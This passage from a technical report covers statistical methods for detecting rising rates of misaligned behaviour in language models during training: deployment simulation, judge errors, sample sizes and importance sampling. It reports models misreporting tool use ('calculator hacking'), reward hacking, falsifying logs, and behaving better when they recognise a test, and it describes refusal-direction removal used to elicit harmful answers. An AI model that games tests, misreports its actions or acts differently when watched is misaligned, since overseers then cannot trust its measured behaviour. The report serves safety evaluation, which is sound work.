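They applied the method to four releases of GPT-5-series reasoning models, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data. The sample excluded business accounts and conversations with file attachments. Of the 20 categories, 11 covered harmful content, and the other nine covered conduct such as lying about tool results, as well as statements by the model that it was being tested.

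The main comparison was between the simulation and the stress-test prompts, on the nine harmful-content categories that both methods covered. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%) and the stress tests in 7 (54%). Three of the stress tests' six misses were on extremist content, where every model had scored zero, so the tests predicted no direction.

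The simulation's advantage disappeared for smaller changes. Subtracting the large changes from the full results leaves 14 cases. The simulation got 8 of them right and the stress tests got 9. This matters for monitoring a training run because many differences between neighboring checkpoints will be small.

The researchers also registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4 before they looked at its traffic. One was that the simulation would predict rates more accurately than assuming they had all stayed the same since GPT-5.2. This hypothesis failed, because the simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66), partly because many rates had barely changed.

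The simulation beat forecasts based on stress tests (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not count this as confirmation because they had corrected an error in the stress-test forecasts after seeing the outcomes. They also predicted that no new kind of misalignment would appear in more than about 0.003% of responses, and their audit of the real traffic found none. That result assumes the audit would notice any new behavior that occurred at least ten times in the sample.

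According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

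To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own real conversations. Any difference between these responses and its real ones had to come from the simulated environment or from chance. They then isolated the effect of the prefixes by comparing these responses with GPT-5.4's responses to prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between their sampling software and ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed it.

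A team monitoring a training run can do a similar check by putting one checkpoint through the whole procedure twice, on different days or different machines. The two rates should agree within sampling error, and if they don't, the measurement has changed.

It should also reuse the same prefixes at every checkpoint. In OpenAI's data, the typical week-to-week variation in a category's rate under a single model was larger than the typical change between models. Changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this, but the mix of conversations probably contributed too. Using new prefixes at each checkpoint would add variation from the mix of conversations to the series.

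Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because a replayed command could delete a real file or send a real message. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the results of tool calls. At first, a model trying to tell real sessions from simulated ones picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A team that uses such a simulator also has to keep the simulator model fixed.

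OpenAI does not expect the method, at the scale of these experiments, to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

Outside researchers can't see private conversations, so OpenAI also tested a public substitute. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. Five OpenAI models each wrote a new final response to every conversation, and a judge scored the responses in 19 categories. For three of the models, the rates differed from those in real traffic by an average factor of roughly 3 or less. In the paper's own comparison, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent traffic.

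Errors with WildChat were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents than in the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they gave a model few chances to misreport a long task. An outside group could use WildChat to track ordinary chat behavior across published checkpoints, but it would need other prompts to track agents.

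These tests all compare releases, not checkpoints within a training run. Two releases differ by months of work, while two neighboring checkpoints may differ by a few dozen steps. If the prefixes and the environment stay the same, some errors should partly cancel between checkpoints, which would help the method. But the published accuracy figures do not show how well the method would detect a slow rise during training.

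### How judge errors hide a rise

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of real cases that it flags. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of clean rollouts that it flags by mistake. If the true rate is p, the observed rate q is

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the judge catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.2% of clean rollouts.

| True rate | Observed rate |
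|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.21% |
| 0.05% | 0.24% |
| 0.10% | 0.28% |
| 1% | 1.00% |
| 10% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 40.1% |

When the true rate doubles from 0.05% to 0.10%, the observed rate rises by only about a sixth. At a true rate of 0.05%, five out of six flagged rollouts are false alarms. The judge's errors also make logistic growth, which should be a straight line in log-odds, look flat at first and then bend upwards, so a steady trend can be mistaken for a sudden onset. The observed rate reaches 50% only when the true rate is about 62%, so the team will record dominance too late.

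Solving the equation for p gives a correction:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

With an observed rate of 0.28%, this gives (0.28% − 0.2%) / (80% − 0.2%), or 0.10%. The correction works only if the team knows f precisely. For example, with an observed rate of 0.24%, using 0.2% for f gives an estimate of 0.05%. If f is really 0.15%, the true rate is 0.11%, more than double that estimate. If f is 0.25%, the formula gives a negative rate.

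In a check of 1,000 clean rollouts, the team can expect two false positives, and the standard error of f will be about 0.14 percentage points, nearly three times the behavior's true rate of 0.05%. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 points would take about 50,000 clean rollouts. Tasks on which the behavior is impossible can supply these easily, since every flag there is a mistake. However, the judge may make different mistakes on other tasks.

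A constant false-positive rate f does less harm to comparisons between checkpoints. The observed rate changes by (s − f) times the change in the true rate, so a constant f adds noise but cannot create a rise by itself. A false-positive rate that drifts during training is more dangerous. If f goes from 0.2% to 0.24% while the true rate stays at 0.05%, the observed rate rises from 0.24% to 0.28%, as it would if the true rate had doubled.

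The judge's sensitivity is hard to measure because the team needs known cases of the behavior, and early in training it has almost none. The team can take cases from a later checkpoint or from a model trained to misbehave, but these may be more blatant than the early ones, which would make the judge look more sensitive than it is.

### How much judges vary

Quan and colleagues compared six language models as judges on 5,021 transcripts from six public datasets. Each judge estimated the probability of reward hacking, and the researchers counted 50% or more as a flag. The false-positive rate was 2.2% for the best judge and 35.3% for the worst. Even 2.2% is far too high for monitoring a rare behavior. If one rollout in 2,000 contained a hack and the judge caught every case, only about one flag in 45 would be real. About half of the test transcripts contained hacks, so an accuracy above 93% on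 them is weak evidence of how well a judge would perform when hacks are that rare.

A stricter threshold lowers the false-positive rate but also the sensitivity. Alternatively, people or a second, more careful judge can check every flagged rollout. At the rates in the table, 10,000 rollouts with a true rate of 0.05% would include about 24 flagged ones, which a person could read in an afternoon. The team has to apply the same second check at every checkpoint.

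The judges' accuracy also depended on the source of the transcripts. On two datasets of long sessions with tools, the four strongest judges that had completed every dataset were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the others, and their sensitivity was 25 to 28 points lower. The datasets differ in several ways, so the length of the sessions may not be the cause. But if it is, a judge could lose sensitivity during an RL run in which the model learns to work longer and use more tools. The observed rate of misaligned behavior could then stay level while the true rate rose.

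Accuracy also varied with the type of hack. The same four judges correctly classified at least 98% of the transcripts involving tampering with the reward code, but only 54% to 72% of those involving manipulation of the surrounding system, a category with at most 43 examples. If a model switches from one kind of hack to another during training, the judge's sensitivity will change. A team can guard against this by hand-labeling a fresh sample of rollouts at several points in the run, including some that the judge did not flag.

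Quan and colleagues also trained a small judge on five of the datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth. Training made the judge better at ranking hacks above clean transcripts on five of the six held-out datasets, but considerably worse on the other. A team that trains its own judge therefore needs to test it on the kind of rollouts the judge will score.

### When the model recognizes the test

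A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Constant recognition makes every measured rate of misaligned behavior too low, but recognition that grows during training lowers later rates more than earlier ones and can hide a rise.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a September 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how often o3 wrote that it was probably in an alignment test during part of its RL training. In alignment tests, the share of rollouts in which it did so rose from 2% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one. The model had not been trained on tests of this kind and had not yet received any safety training. OpenAI later reported that the share stayed at zero throughout in tests of the model's abilities.

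Awareness of being tested also grew in Olmo 3, an openly available model. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* reports that about three more weeks of RL roughly doubled the rate at which the model wrote that it was being tested. According to a summary of related work in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), awareness rose during supervised fine-tuning, fell during DPO and rose again during RL. The decline in instrumental convergence during Olmo 3's RL stage could therefore partly reflect a growing ability to recognize tests.

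There is some evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, describes two experiments from the 2025 study. Covert misbehavior increased when the researchers removed passages in which a model reasoned about being tested, and decreased when they inserted such passages into reasoning that lacked them.

To estimate the size of the bias, suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test and misbehaves at a constant rate otherwise. If recognition rises from 2% to 20.6%, the measured rate falls by 19%. A real increase of 23% would offset that fall and go undetected, but a doubling would still show. The danger is greater if the model recognizes tests without saying so in writing. If true recognition rose from 20% to 80%, even a fourfold increase in misbehavior among rollouts where the model doesn't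 recognize the test would leave the measured rate unchanged.

Growing awareness doesn't always lower the measured rate of misaligned behavior. In one test of o3, the model had to send a safety board a copy of answers it had given in private. It reasoned increasingly about oversight during training, yet its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started. A team therefore can't adjust the measured rates by assuming that every rollout showing awareness would otherwise have been misaligned. The team can plot awareness and the behavior rate on the same prompts, and be suspicious of a flat or falling rate if awareness is rising.

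Tests built from real conversations are much harder for a model to recognize as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use, it labeled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for every group of conventional tests. The model often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. These figures come from one finished model, so they do not show whether the method would remain as convincing throughout a training run.

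Even a large improvement can be ambiguous. In a test of whether o3 would falsify a log, the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% at the late RL checkpoint to 0.7% in the released model. Reasoning about oversight and grading also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about being graded.

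## How many samples each checkpoint needs

Suppose each rollout shows a behavior with probability p, independently of the others. The number of cases in n rollouts then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 1,000 rollouts, this chance reaches 95% only at a rate of about 0.3%.

### What a count of zero rules out

A team that sees no misaligned behavior in n rollouts can still calculate an upper bound on its rate. The team finds this bound, p, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives the rate at which it would see zero cases only 5% of the time. For large n, p is about 3/n. After zero cases in 1,000 rollouts, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%.

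Medical researchers call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug companies use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial had. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The rule can also be used to choose a sample size. Sheahan and Carroll note that a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one case of a behavior with a true rate of about 0.003%.

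The bound is weak evidence that a behavior is absent. A model with a rate of 0.2% produces no cases in 1,000 rollouts about 13.5% of the time, and a model with a rate of 0.0002% does so 99.8% of the time. A count of zero is only about seven times as likely at the lower rate, even though the rates differ by a factor of 1,000. A behavior's rate could therefore double ten times, from 0.0002% to 0.2%, without the behavior appearing in any sample of 1,000 rollouts.

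*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked before accepting a count of zero. For a language model, thoroughness depends largely on what share of misaligned responses the judge catches. If it catches only 80%, the upper bound on the true rate rises from 0.3% to 0.375%.

### Intervals for low counts

When a few cases turn up, the team should report a confidence interval along with the rate. A 95% interval should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples, and the percentage that actually do is called its coverage. The textbook formula, the Wald interval, is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of samples. With no cases, this interval has zero width. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that at a true rate of 0.5%,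 its coverage falls from 94.5% with 591 samples to 79.2% with 592.

There are three common alternatives:

- The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, runs from the 2.5% point of a Beta(x, n − x + 1) distribution to the 97.5% point of a Beta(x + 1, n − x) distribution, where x is the number of cases. Its coverage never falls below 95%.
- The Jeffreys interval comes from Bayesian statistics and takes both points from a Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½) distribution.
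- The Wilson interval uses a normal approximation, as the Wald interval does, but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one.

For a sample of 10,000 rollouts, they give the following 95% limits, in cases per 10,000:

| Cases observed | Wilson | Exact | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.8 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.18 to 5.7 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 0.11 to 4.7 |
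| 2 | 0.55 to 7.3 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 0.42 to 6.4 |
| 5 | 2.1 to 11.7 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 1.9 to 11.0 |
| 10 | 5.4 to 18.4 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 5.1 to 17.7 |

The exact limit after zero cases is 3.7 instead of 3.0 because a two-sided interval allows 2.5% error on each side. A team that wants only an upper bound should use the one-sided version, which gives the rule of three.

Statisticians disagree about which interval to use. Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for small samples and call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" unless the user needs guaranteed coverage. In *Much Ado About Almost Nothing*, Looney and McCracken compared eight methods on a study with no failures in 70 trials and got upper limits from 3.2% to 5.8%. They preferred the exact interval, which had an upper limit of 4.2%, partly because it is moderate in length and easy to compute.

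For monitoring a rare behavior, the exact interval is the best default, because the other two are least reliable at counts of zero and one. If the true rate is just under 0.18/n, about 16% of samples will contain at least one case, and the Wilson interval for those samples will lie entirely above the true rate, which a team could mistake for an increase. The Jeffreys interval's upper limit is too low after zero cases. It excludes a rate of 2.6/n, even though a model with that rate produces no cases 7% of the time. Brown and colleagues describe a modified version that fixes this by using the exact interval's upper limit when the count is zero.

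Guaranteed coverage takes more samples, but estimates of how many more vary. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculated that estimating a rate of 0.1% to within 40% of its value takes about 25,000 samples with the Wilson interval and 34,000 with the exact interval. A formula from Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, gives only about 26,400 for an exact interval of the same total width. The 34,000 figure seems to be what it takes to bring the upper limit alone within 40% of the estimate, and Wilson would need nearly as many samples to do that. The table also shows little difference between the two intervals' upper limits. The main drawback of the exact interval is its lower limit, which makes a team slower to conclude that a rate has passed some threshold.

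EleutherAI first measured cheating at 0.029%, based on two cases, which implies a sample of about 6,900 rollouts. If the rollouts were independent, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.004% to 0.10%, a thirtyfold range. The next measurement was 0.3%, which would be about 20 cases in a sample of the same size. That would be enough to show that cheating had increased, but not by how much.

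### Detecting a change between two checkpoints

To compare two checkpoints, a team has to allow for chance in both counts. Suppose it wants to detect a rise from p₁ to p₂ using n independent rollouts at each checkpoint. The usual formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. If a small rate p doubles, the term in square brackets is about 3p and the denominator is p². Since (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 7.85, the team needs about 23.5/p rollouts at each checkpoint.

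| Increase to detect | Rollouts per checkpoint, starting from 0.1% | Rollouts per checkpoint, starting from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 78,400 | 785,000 |
| 2 times | 23,500 | 235,000 |
| 3 times | 7,830 | 78,500 |
| 5 times | 2,930 | 29,400 |
| 10 times | 1,060 | 10,600 |

Detecting a doubling in the rate of misaligned behavior, from any low starting rate, takes enough rollouts to expect about 24 cases at the first checkpoint and 47 at the second. With 10,000 rollouts per checkpoint, a team can reliably detect a doubling only if the starting rate is at least about 0.24%.

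Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asks whether a rise in misalignment from 0.4% to 0.9% would be a real change. By the formula, an 80% chance of detecting such a rise requires about 4,050 independent responses from each model. Raising that chance to 90% takes 34% more responses, and raising it to 95% takes 66% more. A one-sided test, which looks only for increases, reduces the number of responses needed to detect a doubling from 23.5/p to 18.5/p.

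Judge errors can greatly increase the number of samples needed. With a perfect judge, detecting a doubling from 0.05% takes about 47,000 rollouts per checkpoint. With the judge from the earlier example (80% sensitivity, 0.2% false positives), it takes about 256,000, because the observed rate rises only from 0.24% to 0.28%.

Most of that increase comes from the false positives. If people check every flagged rollout and remove all the false positives, the requirement falls to about 59,000. They would have to read about 300 flagged rollouts across the two checkpoints, but the team would need nearly 400,000 fewer rollouts in total.

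Kaplan, by contrast, found in tests of two small models that asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would have, because the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison. But the models gave well-aligned answers to roughly 60% to 95% of the questions, so misaligned answers were far from rare. Kaplan also estimated the judge's share by scoring the same replies twice, which reveals inconsistency but not mistakes the judge makes every time. For a behavior that occurs once in 2,000 rollouts, reducing false positives can matter far more.

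### Many samples from few prompts

These sample sizes assume independent rollouts, as when a team draws a new prompt at random for each one. If the team runs the same prompts repeatedly, each extra rollout adds less information about how the model behaves on other prompts.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the variance in scores into differences between prompts and randomness in the responses to each prompt. Let V = p(1 − p) be the total variance of a single rollout's result, and let ρ be the share of V that comes from differences between prompts. With N prompts and m rollouts on each, the variance of the estimated rate is

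[ρV + (1 − ρ)V/m] / N = V/(Nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If all Nm rollouts were independent, the variance would be V/(Nm). Reusing prompts multiplies this by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which statisticians call the design effect. With 100 prompts, 100 rollouts on each and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 10,000 rollouts give about as much precision as 1,700 independent ones. More rollouts on the same 100 prompts can't raise this effective sample size above N/ρ, or 2,000.

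The effective sample size shrinks more when a few prompts produce most of the cases. For the earlier Model B, which cheats on two problems out of 1,000, ρ is about 0.5, and the same 10,000 rollouts would be about as informative as 200 independent ones.

In real models, the rate of harmful answers varies widely from prompt to prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Olmo-3-7B to 18%, and each gave none to the rest. The researchers also tested a method that needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples to estimate the rate on a given prompt, but using fewer samples per prompt does not remove the differences between prompts.

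Related prompts can cause the same problem even if each appears only once. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the one calculated as if the questions were independent, a design effect of about 9. Coding tasks from one repository or prompts written from one template may have a similar effect.

RL rollouts come in groups too. A training step with 16 rollouts on each of 16 problems has 256 rollouts, which give about as much information as 146 independent ones if ρ is 0.05.

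The usual remedy is to calculate the error from whole groups of related prompts. Kaplan wrote six versions of each question and calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling whole questions, each with all six versions. To check this method, Kaplan compared two independent samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. On questions about self-interest, the 95% intervals excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, as expected by chance. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for such calculations.

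Resampling doesn't help when there are no cases, because every resample will also contain none. Zero cases in 10,000 rollouts from 100 prompts would give an upper bound of 0.03% on the behavior's rate if the rollouts were independent, or about 0.18% if they were equivalent to 1,700 independent rollouts. The team can't estimate ρ from a count of zero, so the 0.18% bound relies on an assumed value. If 2% of all similar prompts always triggered the behavior, a random set of 100 would include none of them 13% of the time.

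### Reusing the same prompts at each checkpoint

A prompt that often triggers the behavior at one checkpoint will usually do so at the next. A team that uses the same prompts at both checkpoints can subtract the two rates prompt by prompt, which removes much of the variation between prompts. With N prompts, this reduces the variance of the average difference by 2/N times the covariance between the prompts' true rates at the two checkpoints.

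Suppose the rate doubles on every prompt, so the average rises from 1% to 2%. The team runs each prompt 100 times, and ρ is 0.05 at the earlier checkpoint. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the team would need about 216 prompts per checkpoint if it drew new prompts each time, but only about 60 if it reused the same ones.

The gain from reusing prompts depends heavily on the number of rollouts per prompt. With one rollout per prompt, the variance in this example would fall by only about 7%, because most of the noise would come from the randomness of individual responses. The gain also shrinks if the behavior spreads to different prompts as training continues.

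Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because doing so can change the rate being measured and increase the differences between prompts. In one of his examples, setting the temperature to zero triples the variance between prompts, which extra rollouts can't reduce.

If a fixed set of prompts contains none of the prompts on which the behavior is growing, the measured rate will stay flat across checkpoints. The team can keep a fixed set to compare checkpoints and add a smaller set of new prompts at each checkpoint to look for the behavior on other prompts.

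### Dividing the sampling budget

If prompts cost nothing, a team that wants to estimate the average rate should run each one once. With ρ = 0.05, a budget of 10,000 rollouts could buy any of the following:

| Prompts | Rollouts per prompt | Equivalent independent rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 6,900 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,700 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 200 |

In practice, someone may have to write each prompt or build a software environment for it. If preparing a prompt costs c times as much as one rollout, minimizing the variance for a fixed budget gives

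m = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ)

rollouts per prompt. With ρ = 0.05 and c = 20, m is about 19. The formula applies to estimating the rate at one checkpoint. If the team can reuse the prompts at many checkpoints, it can spread the cost of preparing them, which favors having more prompts.

Deciding how to divide rollouts among checkpoints is harder, because the value of an early detection depends on how the behavior grows. In the earlier example, the rate rises from 0.01% to 50% in 1,000 steps. If the growth is logistic, the rate doubles by about step 75 and reaches ten times its starting value at step 250. If the team compares each later checkpoint with the first, detecting the doubling takes 235,000 independent rollouts per checkpoint, while detecting the tenfold rise takes about 10,600. Waiting for the tenfold rise therefore requires over 95% fewer rollouts per checkpoint and still leaves 750 steps before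 the behavior becomes dominant.

Under plain policy-gradient growth, the rate doubles only at about step 500 and reaches ten times its starting value at step 899, with 101 steps left. The larger samples then give the team about 400 more steps to act, so large early samples are most useful in RL runs where the model has to discover the behavior itself.

The first checkpoint should get more rollouts than the others because the team will compare all the others with it. If its rate is known almost perfectly, detecting a doubling takes about 15.7/p rollouts at each later checkpoint instead of 23.5/p. Adding more checkpoints between the first and last helps show when a rise happened, and a trend across many of them can be clear even if no two differ significantly.

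### A cheap screen followed by a deep count

A team can avoid large samples at most checkpoints by sampling in two stages. Suppose the rate of misaligned behavior starts at about 0.01%. The team runs 30,000 prompts once each on the starting checkpoint as a reference. At each of the next 20 checkpoints, it runs a screen of 3,000 different prompts, once each, and has people check every flagged rollout. If they confirm two or more cases, the team runs the 30,000 reference prompts on that checkpoint too.

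| True rate | Chance that the screen triggers a deep count |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4% |
| 0.05% | 44% |
| 0.10% | 80% |
| 0.20% | 98% |

If the rate stays at 0.01%, the screen will trigger a deep count by chance less than once on average over the 20 checkpoints, and the expected total is about 112,000 rollouts, compared with 630,000 for a deep count at every checkpoint. The deep count has about an 80% chance of confirming a fivefold rise, and a better chance for a larger one. If the screen misses a rate of 0.10% at one checkpoint, it has another 80% chance of catching it at the next. Screening therefore uses fewer rollouts but may detect a rise later.

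The deep count should use only new rollouts. A checkpoint that triggers a deep count is more likely than others to have had an unusually high count in the screen by chance, so including the screen's rollouts would exaggerate the rise. Kaplan's work shows how results can shrink when measured again. In a preliminary run, fine-tuning on harmful medical advice lowered a model's score on self-interest by about 18 percentage points. Kaplan chose self-interest for further study partly because of that result, wrote new questions, and found a drop of 12 points.

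The team may also want to run several hundred rollouts of each prompt that produced a case in the screen. This can show whether the behavior is concentrated on a few prompts, but the estimate of the average rate has to exclude these rollouts because the team chose prompts that had already triggered the behavior.

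## Estimating rates too low to count on a given prompt

Detecting a doubling from a rate of 0.001% by direct counting takes about 2.35 million rollouts per checkpoint. Several methods published in 2026 estimate rates this low from far fewer rollouts. Most of them sample from a model that misbehaves often, then calculate how rare the same misbehavior is in the model of interest. They estimate the rate on a given prompt but not how common the dangerous prompts are.

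### Importance sampling step by step

Importance sampling uses two models. The target model is the one whose rate the team wants to know, such as a checkpoint. The altered model is a version of it that shows the behavior much more often. The team then takes four steps:

1. It samples n rollouts on the prompt from the altered model.
2. The judge decides which rollouts show the behavior.
3. For each rollout that does, the team divides the probability that the target model would write exactly that text by the probability that the altered model would. This ratio is the rollout's weight.
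4. The team adds up the weights and divides by n.

In symbols, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ h(yᵢ) × P(yᵢ)/Q(yᵢ)

where h(yᵢ) is 1 if rollout yᵢ shows the behavior and 0 otherwise, P is its probability under the target model, and Q is its probability under the altered model. To get P or Q, the team runs the finished text through the model once and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens.

Suppose the altered model fails in 30% of its rollouts, and each failing text is 3,000 times less likely under the target model than under the altered one. In 1,000 rollouts, the team sees about 300 failures, each with a weight of 1/3,000. The weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated failure rate of 0.01% for the target model. The standard error is about 5% of the estimate. Direct counting would need about 4.3 million rollouts to be as precise.

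The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true rate, as long as the altered model has some chance of writing every failing text that the target model can write. But equal weights are the best case, and long rollouts tend to have very uneven weights. A weight is a product over all the tokens in a response, so small differences between the two models' token probabilities compound. If the altered model makes every token 2% more likely than the target model does, the weight is about 1/2.7 for a response of 50 tokens and about 1/20,000 for one of 500.

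Importance sampling also doesn't reduce the error from the judge's false positives. In the example, the target model writes clean responses more often than the altered model does, so clean responses have an average weight of about 1.4. If the judge wrongly flags one of the 700 clean rollouts, the estimate rises from 0.01% to about 0.15%. People should therefore check the flagged rollouts with the largest weights, which will usually be few.

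### Choosing the altered model

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the 313 harmful requests described earlier. They first measured how much an evaluation can miss by sampling only one answer per request. The table compares one answer per request at temperature 0 with 10,000 per request at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, temperature zero | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
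|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The researchers made harmful answers more common with activation steering, which changes a model's behavior by editing its activations as it writes. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction associated with refusal. Removing part of that direction from the activations makes the model refuse less often.

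Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but it also moves the altered model further from the target model, so the weights vary more. Two other settings keep the models closer together. With mixing, the program draws each token from a weighted average of the two models' probabilities, so the altered model can write anything the target model can. With switching, the altered model writes only the first few tokens and the target model writes the rest. The later tokens have the same probability under both models and cancel out of the weight.

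Angell and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to choose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point together. They sampled a pilot batch using random combinations of the settings, gave each harmful response an importance weight, and picked the combination under which those responses had the highest weighted average log-probability. They ran this search on a tenth of the requests and used the chosen combination for all the requests.

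With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates mostly agreed with direct counts from 10,000. The researchers also estimated rates of sycophancy and hallucination, using 20 leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination.

These comparisons can't test the method at rates far below 0.01%. At 0.01%, 10,000 samples contain one case on average, which is too few for a precise check. The comparisons also leave out requests with a direct count of zero. Some of the method's estimates are much lower, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4, and nobody could feasibly check that by counting.

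An accurate estimate for one prompt may not hold for a paraphrase. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate of harmful answers was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. Direct sampling on a subset of 100 requests, with 100 responses to each, supported the general pattern. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst rewordings. A team tracking a very low rate on a single prompt should therefore track several versions of that prompt.

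### When the altered model fails in other ways

Suppose a target model deletes a failing test in 0.01% of its rollouts on coding tasks, and in another 0.01% writes code that recognizes the test's inputs and returns the expected answers, so it cheats in 0.02% of rollouts overall. The altered model writes such code in 30% of its rollouts but deletes a test in only 0.001%.

In 99% of batches of 1,000 altered rollouts, no deletion will appear, and the estimate will be about 0.01%, half the true rate of 0.02%. In the remaining 1%, a deletion will usually appear once with a weight of 10 and raise the estimate to about 1%, or 50 times the true rate. The estimates average out to the true rate over many batches, but almost no batch comes close to it.

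Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz documented a miss of this kind in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026). They sampled from increasingly altered versions of a model and reweighted the results to estimate 35 failure rates that they had also counted directly. At a moderate setting, all 35 estimates were within a factor of three of the counts. At a stronger setting, the typical error was 1.33-fold, but one estimate was 283 times too low. At the moderate setting, a single text had supplied 99.1% of the estimate for that same failure rate, and that text did not appear in the sample drawn at the stronger setting.

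A team can calculate what share of an estimate comes from its largest weight, and distrust the estimate if that share is high. This check can't detect a failure that never appeared in the samples.

### Logit-path extrapolation

Another method avoids weights by fitting a line. A model calculates its token probabilities from scores called logits. Logit-path extrapolation runs the target model and a less safe version of it side by side and averages their scores at every token:

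mixed score = α × target score + (1 − α) × less safe score

Setting α = 1 gives the target model, and α = 0 gives the less safe one. The team measures the failure rate at values of α where failures are common and plots the logarithm of the rate against α. If the points lie on a straight line, the team extends it to α = 1.

Suppose failures occur in 10% of rollouts at α = 0.4, 3% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.6. The rate falls about tenfold for every 0.2 added to α, so it should fall by another factor of 100 between 0.6 and 1, to 0.01% for the target model.

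The extrapolation magnifies noise in the measurements. If the team ran 100 rollouts at each setting, the three rates come from 10, 3 and 1 failures. One more failure at α = 0.6 would make the fitted line less steep and raise the estimate for the target model from 0.01% to 0.07%.

The method's developers tested it on Qwen3-4B and a version of that model with its refusal direction removed. They took harmful requests that Qwen3-4B had refused in all of 100 rollouts, and used the method to predict which of these the model would comply with at least once in 100,000. The predictions were as good as those from direct sampling with up to 30 times as many rollouts. This reduction in rollouts applies to sorting requests into two groups, which is easier than estimating their rates accurately.

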